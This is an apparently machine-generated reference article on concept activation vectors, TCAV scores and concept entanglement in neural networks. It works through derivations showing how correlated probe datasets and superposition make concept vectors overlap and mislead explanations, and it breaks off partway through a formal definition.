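# Concept entanglement in neural networks and the assumptions behind concept-based explanations

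## What do concept-based explanations assume?

Concept-based explanations describe how a neural network works in terms people already use, such as "striped", "bearded" or "wheel". Researchers developed them mainly for image classifiers. A classifier passes an image's pixels through a stack of numerical layers and produces a score for each class, such as zebra or fire engine. The layers in between have no human labels, so a concept-based method usually adds them after training. It searches a layer for something that corresponds to a concept, most often a direction, and then measures how the output changes when the layer's values move that way.

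The older alternative is the saliency map, which colours the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive but doesn't show what the network found there. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test of how much this limitation matters. The experimenters took pictures of objects with a caption at the bottom, such as a cab with the word "cab", and trained some networks to rely on the object and others to rely on the caption. They then asked fifty people which of the two a given network used. With saliency maps, 52 per cent answered correctly, which is about chance, while with concept scores people were almost always right.

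The clarity of concept-based explanations depends on accurate labels. A vector that an analyst labels "striped" may also carry information about "red". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues call this concept entanglement in *Explaining Explainability* (2024). Whether it arises depends on how the network represents concepts, and the standard methods assume a good deal about that.

### From pictures to a vector

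The analysis starts by cutting the network in two at a chosen layer:

$$f(x) = l(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ (the feature extractor) covers the layers up to the cut, and $l$ (the head) covers the rest. For each picture, $g$ outputs a list of numbers, the activations of its last layer. This list, called an activation vector, is a point in a space with one axis per number. The latent space is the space of all such vectors, one for each input. Real latent spaces are large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 dimensions after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and over a million in the last layer of a more recent model.

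*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which most of the later work builds on. To build a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects positive examples, such as photographs of striped things, and negative examples, usually random photographs. These two sets form the probe dataset. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be a class the network was trained to recognize. Some of the original experiments used 30 pictures from a search engine. In practice, the concept is therefore whatever the positive examples share that the negative examples lack.

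Next the analyst runs both sets through $g$ and fits a linear classifier to the resulting activation vectors. It consists of a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that, for an activation vector $h$,

$$v \cdot h + b > 0 \text{ for positives}, \qquad v \cdot h + b < 0 \text{ for negatives.}$$

The points where the expression equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space. The CAV is the vector $v$ that is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points towards the positives. The inequalities describe a perfect split, but Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 per cent accuracy in practice, and that analysts take high accuracy as evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

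There are several ways to fit the boundary. The original software uses a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A simpler recipe averages the positives, averages the negatives and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the positives, and was on average 46 times faster than the support vector machine. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) proved that when there are equally many positives and negatives, the FastCAV vector has the same direction as the difference of means and half its length. The support vector machine gives the same direction as both under stronger conditions, namely that the activations are high-dimensional and the two groups form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal spread.

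### The TCAV score

So far the head has played no part. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, brings it in by asking what happens to the output when the activations move a little way along the CAV. Write $l_k$ for the head's output for class $k$. The sensitivity of that class to the concept, for one picture $x$, is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{l_k(g(x) + \varepsilon v) - l_k(g(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla l_k(g(x)) \cdot v.$$

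If it is positive, a small step towards "more striped" raises the zebra output for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this is so:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of } x \text{ in class } k}$$

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give the usual interpretation of the score in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes pictures towards the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score counts signs and ignores sizes. Kim and colleagues chose this to make the score easier to interpret, but noted that one could also take the sizes into account.

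Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random pictures, and run a t-test on whether the scores differ from 0.5. A common variant compares them with the scores of CAVs trained only on random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst can get 0.7 for a concept in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random pictures grows, but the variance of the score need not fall with it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the score counting only the sign of each picture's sensitivity, so that when the true sensitivity is near zero, a tiny change in the CAV can change whether the picture is counted. It replaces the count with a smooth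 function that gives a sensitivity near zero a value of about 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

A concept that passes the test has a consistent effect on the output along its vector. But retraining the vector against random pictures, however many times, can't show whether it represents stripes.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons, so it represents each picture as a point $(h_1, h_2)$. The two concepts are "striped" and "grass", and the probe dataset has four pictures.

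| Picture | Striped? | Grass? | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on a meadow | yes | yes | (11, 4) |
| Striped shirt | yes | no | (3, 10) |
| Cow on a meadow | no | yes | (8, 0) |
| Plain shirt | no | no | (0, 6) |

Neither neuron alone can separate the striped pictures from the unstriped ones, but a combination of the two can. The first neuron has values 11 and 3 for striped pictures and 8 and 0 for the others, so no threshold works, and none works for the second neuron either. The striped pictures average (7, 7) and the unstriped ones (4, 3). The difference is (3, 4), which gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Along this direction, both striped pictures have the value 9.8 and both unstriped ones 4.8, so a boundary at 7.3 separates them. A support vector machine would find the same boundary. The same steps for "grass" give averages of (9.5, 2) and (1.5, 8), a difference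 of (8, −6), and the CAV (0.8, −0.6).

Now suppose the head computes the zebra output as

$$l_{\text{zebra}}(h) = h_2 - 2\max(0,\; h_1 - 8)$$

and that four zebra pictures have activations (4, 9), (5, 8), (6, 9) and (10, 7). For the first three, $h_1$ is below 8, the gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to stripes is $0 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. For the fourth the gradient is (−2, 1) and the sensitivity is $-1.2 + 0.8 = -0.4$. Three signs out of four are positive, so the TCAV score of "striped" for zebra is 0.75. The sensitivities to grass are −0.6 three times and −2.2 once, which makes a score of 0. (Four pictures are of course far too few for the test above.) Had the fourth sensitivity to stripes been −40, the score would still be 0.75. And had the head been linear, with one gradient for all pictures, only scores of 0 and 1 would have been possible. Many classifiers do have a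 linear head after their last hidden layer, up to the final conversion into probabilities.

The CAVs for stripes and grass are at right angles ($0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.6) = 0$), so a step towards more stripes does not change the grass reading. The choice of pictures helped, because grass appears in half of the striped pictures and half of the unstriped ones and so cannot help to tell them apart. Some analysts balance their examples this way on purpose. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, a 2025 study of endoscopy images, tests the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", which often appear in the same picture. Its example sets for "polyp" contain 20 pictures with instruments among the positives and 20 among the negatives.

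### Concepts as parts of a picture

TCAV treats a picture as a whole. A related task, concept segmentation, is to identify which pixels belong to the concept. It relies on the filters of a convolutional network, which are small pattern detectors that slide over the picture. Each filter produces a coarse map of where it responded.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched concepts to single filters. Their method, often shortened to NetDissect, sets a threshold for each filter so that only the top 0.5 per cent of its responses across the dataset exceed it. The method enlarges the map to the size of the picture, marks the area above the threshold as $M$, and compares it with a human annotator's mask $L$ of the concept, by the ratio of shared area to total area:

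$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over the dataset, and a filter counts as a detector for the concept when the ratio exceeds 0.04. If a filter exceeds this threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the top-ranked label. They also tested whether it makes sense to look for concepts in single filters. They applied a random rotation to mix the 256 filters of one layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotation preserves everything the layer encodes, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

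Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, kept the thresholded maps but learned a weighted sum of them for each concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the map of filter $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. NetDissect is the special case in which all the weight is on one filter. Over 682 concepts, the weighted sums did better on average than the best single filter, by as much as a factor of four for some colours. Segmentation worked best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The weight vector $w$ corresponds to a CAV, but applies to pixels instead of whole images.

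### Who still uses these vectors

Researchers still use concept vectors, though the papers that introduced NetDissect, Net2Vec and TCAV date from 2017 and 2018. Wenkmann and Garreau call TCAV a "foundational framework" for later concept-based work. *ConEx* (October 2026), a method for concept-aware saliency maps, builds its CAVs by the difference of means. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) splits a vision model into encoder and head and assumes that networks represent concepts as directions. Outside vision, researchers have used CAVs to track which chess concepts AlphaZero learned through self-play. They have also used them for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations.

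CAVs are common in research but rare in the clinic. According to *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), they appeal to people auditing finished models because they require labelled examples but no retraining or access to the original training data. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, a 2026 study, applies TCAV to a skin-lesion classifier, though with a test set of only 40 images. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), TCAV "remains largely research-focused". *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, reports that medical imaging researchers have not explored concept-based explanations extensively, perhaps because somebody has to assemble the example sets.

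### The five assumptions

Someone who reads a TCAV score as a fact about stripes and zebras relies on five assumptions. The literature discusses them in different places, and both the grouping and its name, the *strong explainability assumptions*, are this reference's own.

The *separability assumption* says that a flat boundary in the latent space divides examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, call this the "crucial assumption" of the CAV method and report that it is the main target of the method's critics. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists as a pitfall that TCAV "assumes linear separability of concepts in latent space". When the vector comes from a classifier, low accuracy reveals a failure to separate the two sets. But the difference of means yields a vector for any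 two sets of images, so an analyst who does not also check the accuracy will not notice the failure.

The *single-direction assumption* is that the same direction represents all examples of a concept, with no distinct sub-concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar write that existing methods assume the examples lie "in a fixed direction" of the latent space. This is a stronger assumption than linear separability. For example, nearby cars and distant cars could form two separate clusters on the same side of a hyperplane, which would make "car" separable even though the hyperplane's normal describes neither cluster well. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) question both whether a straight line leads from less of a concept to more of it and whether one estimated vector can express that line.

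The *one-concept assumption* is that the vector encodes the concept it is labelled with and nothing else. Nicolson and colleagues point out that analysts make this assumption implicitly whenever they name a CAV after its probe dataset, because they treat the label as "a complete and accurate description of the information encoded by the vector". *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses the same idea as a standard for evaluating subspaces, of which a vector is the one-dimensional case. By this standard, a good subspace for a concept represents only that concept, and erasing it does not damage other concepts. When the one-concept assumption does not hold, the concepts are entangled.

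The *non-overlap assumption* is that different concepts occupy distinct parts of the latent space. Activations for a bus, for example, must not fall in the same region as those for a truck, although a single image can still show both stripes and grass. The main critics of this assumption, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), argue in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that neither single vectors nor "strictly separable regions" can express confusion between concepts such as bus and truck.

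The last assumption, the *use assumption*, is that the network's output depends on the concept through the direction or region in which the method found it. In the 2026 paper, Schnoor and colleagues treat the linear classifier's accuracy as evidence about whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivities as evidence about whether it uses the concept for its prediction. Rane and colleagues instead group CAVs with plain linear classifiers, as methods for answering the question "is this concept predictable from a DNN layer's representation?" That is a little unfair to TCAV, whose derivative is computed through the head. But TCAV takes the derivative along a direction that comes from the classifier, which is trained without any information about the head. If the network processes stripes in some other way, the derivative along the CAV will not detect it. Yeh and colleagues add that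 even a sound TCAV score establishes only that a concept is related to the prediction, and that the most important concept may be one that nobody thought to test.

Not every concept-based method needs all five assumptions. Most represent a concept by a vector, as Nicolson and colleagues observe, but there are other approaches. A concept activation region (CAR) is a part of the latent space where examples of a concept are dense, and it may be curved or in several pieces. A local concept embedding (LoCE) is a vector fitted to one image to separate the concept's pixels from the background, and many such vectors form a distribution. A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict labelled concepts, then to predict its output from those concepts alone.

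| Representation | Separability | Single direction | One concept | Non-overlap | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron or filter (NetDissect) | assumed, on one axis | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Vector (CAV) | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | tested, along the vector only |
| Region (CAR) | dropped | dropped | assumed | disputed | assumed |
| Distribution (LoCE) | assumed within each image | dropped | assumed | dropped | assumed |
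| Concept bottleneck model | a goal of training | a goal of training | assumed | assumed | built in |

The entry is "disputed" because researchers disagree about what one assumes by representing a concept as a region. Mikriukov and colleagues hold that using regions still assumes that the space divides cleanly. Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that the concept be "mostly present" inside its region, and they provide a way to measure how much the regions of two concepts overlap. Each region still has a sharp border, however, so every point lies either inside or outside it.

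The last column does not improve steadily from top to bottom. A region's score is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside it. This calculation uses no derivative, so it does not involve the model's head. The region method therefore relaxes the first two assumptions but relies more on the fifth than TCAV does. The bottleneck model satisfies the fifth by design, because it computes its output only from the predicted concepts, but someone has to choose and label those concepts before training.

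## Why do separate concepts end up in overlapping directions?

A network's CAVs for distinct concepts, such as beards and neckties, can point in similar directions. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted CAVs for attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They compared the cosines between the vectors with how often the attributes occur together. (The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) The attributes fall into much the same groups on both measures. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together and have very similar CAVs. "Mustache" and "makeup" rarely occur together, and their CAVs tend to point in opposite directions.

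Researchers use "entanglement" for two different causes of overlap between concept vectors. The network may store two concepts in overlapping directions, or the fitting procedure may produce overlapping vectors for concepts that the network stores separately. Erogullari and colleagues attribute the overlap both to the network's encodings and to the practice of fitting each CAV independently. An analyst needs to know which cause is present, because a better probe dataset can fix an overlap that comes from the fitting but not one that is in the network.

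A concept's stored direction is the change in the activations when the concept appears and everything else in the picture stays the same. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this change with pairs of images, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp pasted on. Such pairs are easy to make for a timestamp but hard to make for a concept like a beard.

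### Overlap inside the network

Small artificial networks get around this difficulty, because their stored directions can be read straight from the weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of $n$ numbers, called features, into $m$ numbers and then to reconstruct the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the $i$-th column of $W$ is the stored direction of feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring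 directions were then 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, even though the features were unrelated.

Elhage and colleagues call this superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active. Rare features are seldom active together, so they interfere little, and the ReLU with a slightly negative $b$ removes much of the interference that remains. But superposition alone doesn't explain the overlap between beards and neckties, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of dimensions therefore has room for many concepts with small cosines between them.

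Large cosines need a further cause, and co-occurrence in the training data is the obvious candidate. Elhage and colleagues tested this with features that were always active together. When the network had enough dimensions, it stored these features at right angles. When it had to fit three correlated pairs into two dimensions, it placed the members of each pair side by side. When it had capacity for only one of two correlated features $a$ and $b$, it stored their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and lost the difference between them, which no choice of probe dataset can recover.

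Correlations in the inputs also determine which features end up in neighbouring directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten toy models per condition and compared the cosines between the same pairs of classes across models. Agreement between models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.17 or 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs and between 0.80 and 0.92 with what the paper calls global correlations. So without correlations, which features overlap depends largely on chance in training.

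These toy features are either independent or correlated in very simple ways. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text instead. Their features were 10,000 common words, each marked as present or absent in a passage from Wikipedia, and their network reconstructed word $i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

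where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its stored direction. The sum is the interference. Elhage and colleagues had treated it mostly as noise to be removed, but when words are correlated it can help. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of one is evidence for the other. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word present. In 81 per cent of the real passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

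The amount of overlap depends on the number of dimensions available and on the training method. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that storing $d$ features separately takes weights whose squares add up to about $d$, while a solution that exploits correlations in $m$ dimensions needs only about $m$. Many large networks are trained with weight decay, so they may store correlated concepts in overlapping directions even when they have spare dimensions. However, these results come from small autoencoders, and Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete account of when each arrangement arises.

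Overlap doesn't necessarily destroy information. The network represented the twelve months in a circle, with no two at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered them, accounting for 98 per cent of the variance.

Networks tend to represent mutually exclusive concepts as opposite directions. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, when only one of two features could be active at a time, the network stored them in opposite directions. Interference between them is then negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes such structural interference, in which features share a subspace because they are related, from incidental interference. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace, and those of a coin share another that is orthogonal to the first.

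Some overlap comes from the task rather than from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell where one American city lies relative to another, and showed it each pair only once. The network learned something close to a map, from which a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities the probe had not been fitted on. Cities close together on this map have similar coordinates in the layer because the task requires it, even if they rarely appear together.

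### Overlap from the fitting

A short calculation shows that fitted vectors can overlap strongly even when the network stores the concepts at right angles. Suppose that

$$h = c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The number $c_1$ is +1 if a picture has the first concept and −1 if it doesn't, with equal odds, and $c_2$ does the same for the second concept. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero, is independent of both concepts and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. In the probe dataset the concepts have a correlation of 0.6. This means that 80 per cent of the pictures with the first concept also have the second, as do 20 per cent of the pictures without the first.

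Take the difference of means first. Among the positives for concept 1, $c_1$ is always 1 and $c_2$ averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Among the negatives both signs are reversed. So

$$\mu_+ = u_1 + 0.6\,u_2, \qquad \mu_- = -u_1 - 0.6\,u_2, \qquad v_1 = \mu_+ - \mu_- = 2\,(u_1 + 0.6\,u_2).$$

By symmetry, $v_2 = 2\,(0.6\,u_1 + u_2)$. The cosine between the two CAVs is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6}{1 + 0.6^2} = \frac{1.2}{1.36} \approx 0.88.$$

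Least squares is a different way to fit the vector. It looks for the $w_1$ that makes $w_1\cdot h$ the best prediction of $c_1$, and the solution is $w_1 = \Sigma^{-1} E[h\,c_1]$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $E$ is the average. In coordinates along $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1+\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E[h\,c_1] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2 - 0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 + \sigma^2 \\ 0.6\,\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

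Without noise the second coordinate is zero, so $w_1 = u_1$, and likewise $w_2 = u_2$. The cosine is 0, as it should be. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $w_1$ is proportional to (1.64, 0.6) and $w_2$ to (0.6, 1.64), and the cosine is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.64 \times 0.6}{1.64^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.65.$$

When noise obscures the first concept's own signal, the second concept becomes useful as additional evidence. As the noise grows, $w_1$ turns towards $u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$, the direction that the difference of means gives at any noise level.

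Now reverse the situation. Let the network store the concepts in overlapping directions with a cosine of 0.6, and let the probe dataset be balanced, so that the correlation is zero. The difference of means then gives exactly $2u_1$ and $2u_2$. Least squares without noise gives a $w_1$ perpendicular to $u_2$, because a good predictor of the first concept mustn't respond to the second. Here are the cosines between the fitted vectors in both cases:

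| | Difference of means | Least squares, no noise | Least squares, noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at right angles, correlation 0.6 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Stored at cosine 0.6, no correlation | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.07 |

A cosine between CAVs is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In the second row, least squares barely detects a real overlap when there is moderate noise. Erogullari and colleagues used a method equivalent to the difference of means and took both the training images and the probe dataset from CelebA, so the match they found would appear even if the network stored every attribute at right angles to the others. For the difference of means, a balanced probe dataset removes this ambiguity, because any remaining overlap comes from the network. But this holds only for the concepts that were balanced.

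Mutually exclusive concepts raise the same problem with the sign reversed. Suppose every picture is red, blue or green, equally often, and the network stores the colours in three perpendicular directions. The difference of means for red is $u_R - \tfrac12 u_B - \tfrac12 u_G$, and its cosine with the corresponding vector for blue is −0.5. A support vector machine finds the same direction. Nicolson and colleagues observed negative cosines between colour CAVs and concluded that the network encodes the colours in negatively related directions, so that "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". The CAV for red does point away from blue and green, but the negative cosines alone don't show that the network encodes the colours this way, because perpendicular directions can produce them too.

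### Filters and patterns

The two columns of least-squares results differ from the difference of means because least squares gives a vector for detecting the concept from the activations, while the difference of means describes how the activations change with the concept. Pahde and colleagues, following earlier work in neuroimaging, call the first vector a filter and the second a pattern. (A filter here is a set of weights over a whole layer, unlike the small filters of a convolutional network.) Most CAVs are filters, since they come from linear classifiers.

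Let $A$ be a matrix with one activation vector per row, and $t$ the column of concept labels. The two objectives are

$$\text{filter:}\ \min_{v,\,b}\ \lVert t - Av - b\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{pattern:}\ \min_{v,\,b}\ \lVert A - t\,v^\top - b\rVert_2$$

where $b$ is an intercept and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The filter objective predicts labels from activations, and the pattern objective predicts activations from labels. The pattern objective breaks down into a separate regression for each neuron, with the solution

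$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(A, t)}{\text{var}(t)}.$$

If the labels are 1 and 0 and a share $p$ of the examples is positive, the covariance is $p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so the Pattern-CAV of Pahde and colleagues is the difference of means, at least for yes-or-no concepts.

They argue against filters by pointing to distractors, their term for everything in the activations that is unrelated to the label. Suppose a concept changes only the first of two neurons, while noise moves both neurons up and down together. The best filter for detecting the concept subtracts the second neuron from the first, which cancels the noise. Its weights are (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the concept's true direction, (1, 0), which is also the pattern. The filter therefore gives a large weight to a neuron that has no information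 about the concept.

Filters are also sensitive to the scale of each neuron's activations. If one neuron's activations are multiplied by 1,000, the concept's true direction grows by that factor along the neuron's axis, while the neuron's weight in an unpenalized logistic regression shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling the neurons before fitting helps, though Pahde and colleagues report that people commonly skip this step.

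They tested this on image classifiers with concepts they had planted: timestamps on skin photographs, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and parts of computer-generated birds. The pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, for all three datasets. The filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. In the bird dataset, exactly one part defined each class, so a correct TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Patterns gave the most extreme score possible for all three networks tested, while filters did so for only one.

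But the proof that patterns are robust to noise assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts among the distractors, so a correlated concept violates this assumption. In the worked example, the pattern is 31 degrees from $u_1$, while the filter with noise variance 1 is only 20 degrees away. In the bird dataset, the parts that didn't define the class were chosen at random, which favours patterns. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

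A filter can use features outside the concept even when the concept's own signal is perfect. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) considered a layer that stores a concept in its own coordinates, which suffice to classify every example. They proved that a classifier with the widest possible margin will still use other coordinates if those help with the examples closest to the boundary. For example, suppose the positives are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), the negatives are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), and only the first coordinate belongs to the concept. A boundary based on that coordinate alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1, but the direction (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally, gives the widest margin, 1.41. The difference of means is (4, 0), which points exactly along the concept's coordinate, because the second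 coordinate averages zero in both groups.

A pattern is distorted when another concept occurs more often among the positive examples than among the negative ones. A filter can be distorted for the same reason, and also by correlated noise, differences in scale or a few examples near the boundary. Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns when the direction matters, as in TCAV or steering, and filters for detecting whether an image contains the concept. That seems sensible, provided the analyst checks the probe dataset for co-occurring concepts before trusting a pattern.

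### The choice of probe dataset

In practice, analysts have mostly used whatever datasets had concept labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained one scene-classification network twice, using two labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one CAV on each dataset. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the average cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

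Other methods' results also depended on the collection used. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with NetDissect, and 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled a detector for pool tables using ADE20k and for horses using Pascal. A simpler method, which fits the network's predictions with a weighted sum of concepts, explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, and by playthings and roads with the other.

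Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different contents of the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, so that the explanation is relevant to the pictures the network normally handles. But in the worked example, if beards and neckties go together in the training data, such a probe dataset will reproduce the correlation, and the fitted vectors will overlap. Balancing the concepts removes the correlation but makes the pictures less typical.

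Some of the disagreement between the two collections may also be sampling noise, since filters fitted to few examples in many dimensions are unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this instability on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, fitting 50 CAVs at a time, each with 10 to 300 random negatives. They compared methods at equal computing time only on tabular data, where the difference of means varied least. They recommend that method, with as many random examples as possible, for a stable direction. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging many runs with fewer examples each.

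The choice of negatives, the non-concept examples, also affects what the vector means. Schnoor and colleagues showed that a CAV can depend on this "rather arbitrary" choice strongly enough for an adversary to exploit it. Two CAVs can resemble each other merely because they share negatives. If two concepts and the shared negatives have means $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_0$, all perpendicular and of length 1, the CAVs are $u_1 - u_0$ and $u_2 - u_0$, and their cosine is 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this kind of effect in a melanoma classifier, where CAVs for opposite medical concepts were similar.

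Adding more examples doesn't fix any of this. Wenkmann and Garreau studied variance around a limit, and that limit depends on the positives and on the population the negatives come from. In the worked example, a larger probe dataset with the same correlation gives a more precise estimate of $u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$.

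## How does entanglement mislead an explanation?

A concept can get the highest possible TCAV score even though it has no effect on the output. This happens when its CAV leans slightly towards a second concept that does have an effect. As in the derivation of overlapping CAVs, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the perpendicular directions, each of length 1, in which a network stores two concepts. Let the head's output for class $k$ depend only on the second concept:

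$$l_k(h) = s(u_2 \cdot h)$$

Here $s$ is any function whose slope $s'$ is positive everywhere. If the CAV for the first concept is $v_1 = u_1 + \delta u_2$, the sensitivity of the class to it is

$$S_k = \nabla l_k(h) \cdot v_1 = s'(u_2 \cdot h)\; u_2 \cdot (u_1 + \delta u_2) = \delta\, s'(u_2 \cdot h).$$

For any $\delta$ above zero, this sensitivity is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, the CAV is less than six degrees away from $u_1$, and the sensitivity is only a tenth of what it is along $u_2$. But the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so both concepts score 1. With $\delta = -0.1$, the first concept would score 0.

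The usual checks, starting with accuracy, don't catch this. If each concept is +1 when present and −1 when absent, and there is no noise, then $v_1 \cdot h = c_1 + 0.1\,c_2$. This is 0.9 or 1.1 for pictures with the first concept and −0.9 or −1.1 for pictures without it, so the CAV separates them perfectly, as it would for any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Accuracy on the training pictures is even weaker evidence, because a layer usually has far more dimensions than there are examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found all 148 tested concepts perfectly separable on the training samples, but does not treat the resulting CAVs as the true concept directions.

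The significance test doesn't help either. Suppose that $\delta$ varies from one retraining to the next, following a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. About 98 per cent of the CAVs have a positive $\delta$ and a score of 1, so the average score is 0.98, which is clearly different from 0.5. With four times as many examples, the standard deviation would halve and the average would rise above 0.9999.

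The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues takes account of the sensitivity's size, but it does no better here. In the calibrated version, each picture contributes $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity across refits. In this example $S/\tau = 0.1/0.05 = 2$, which gives 0.98 again. Schnoor and colleagues interpret this number as the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. It is positive, so the score is right about the vector, but the vector's label is wrong.

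### A strict definition

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement formally. Let $A^+$ and $A^-$ be the activation vectors of the positive and negative examples of a concept $c_2$. The CAV $v_{c_1}$ of another concept is entangled with $c_2$ if and only if

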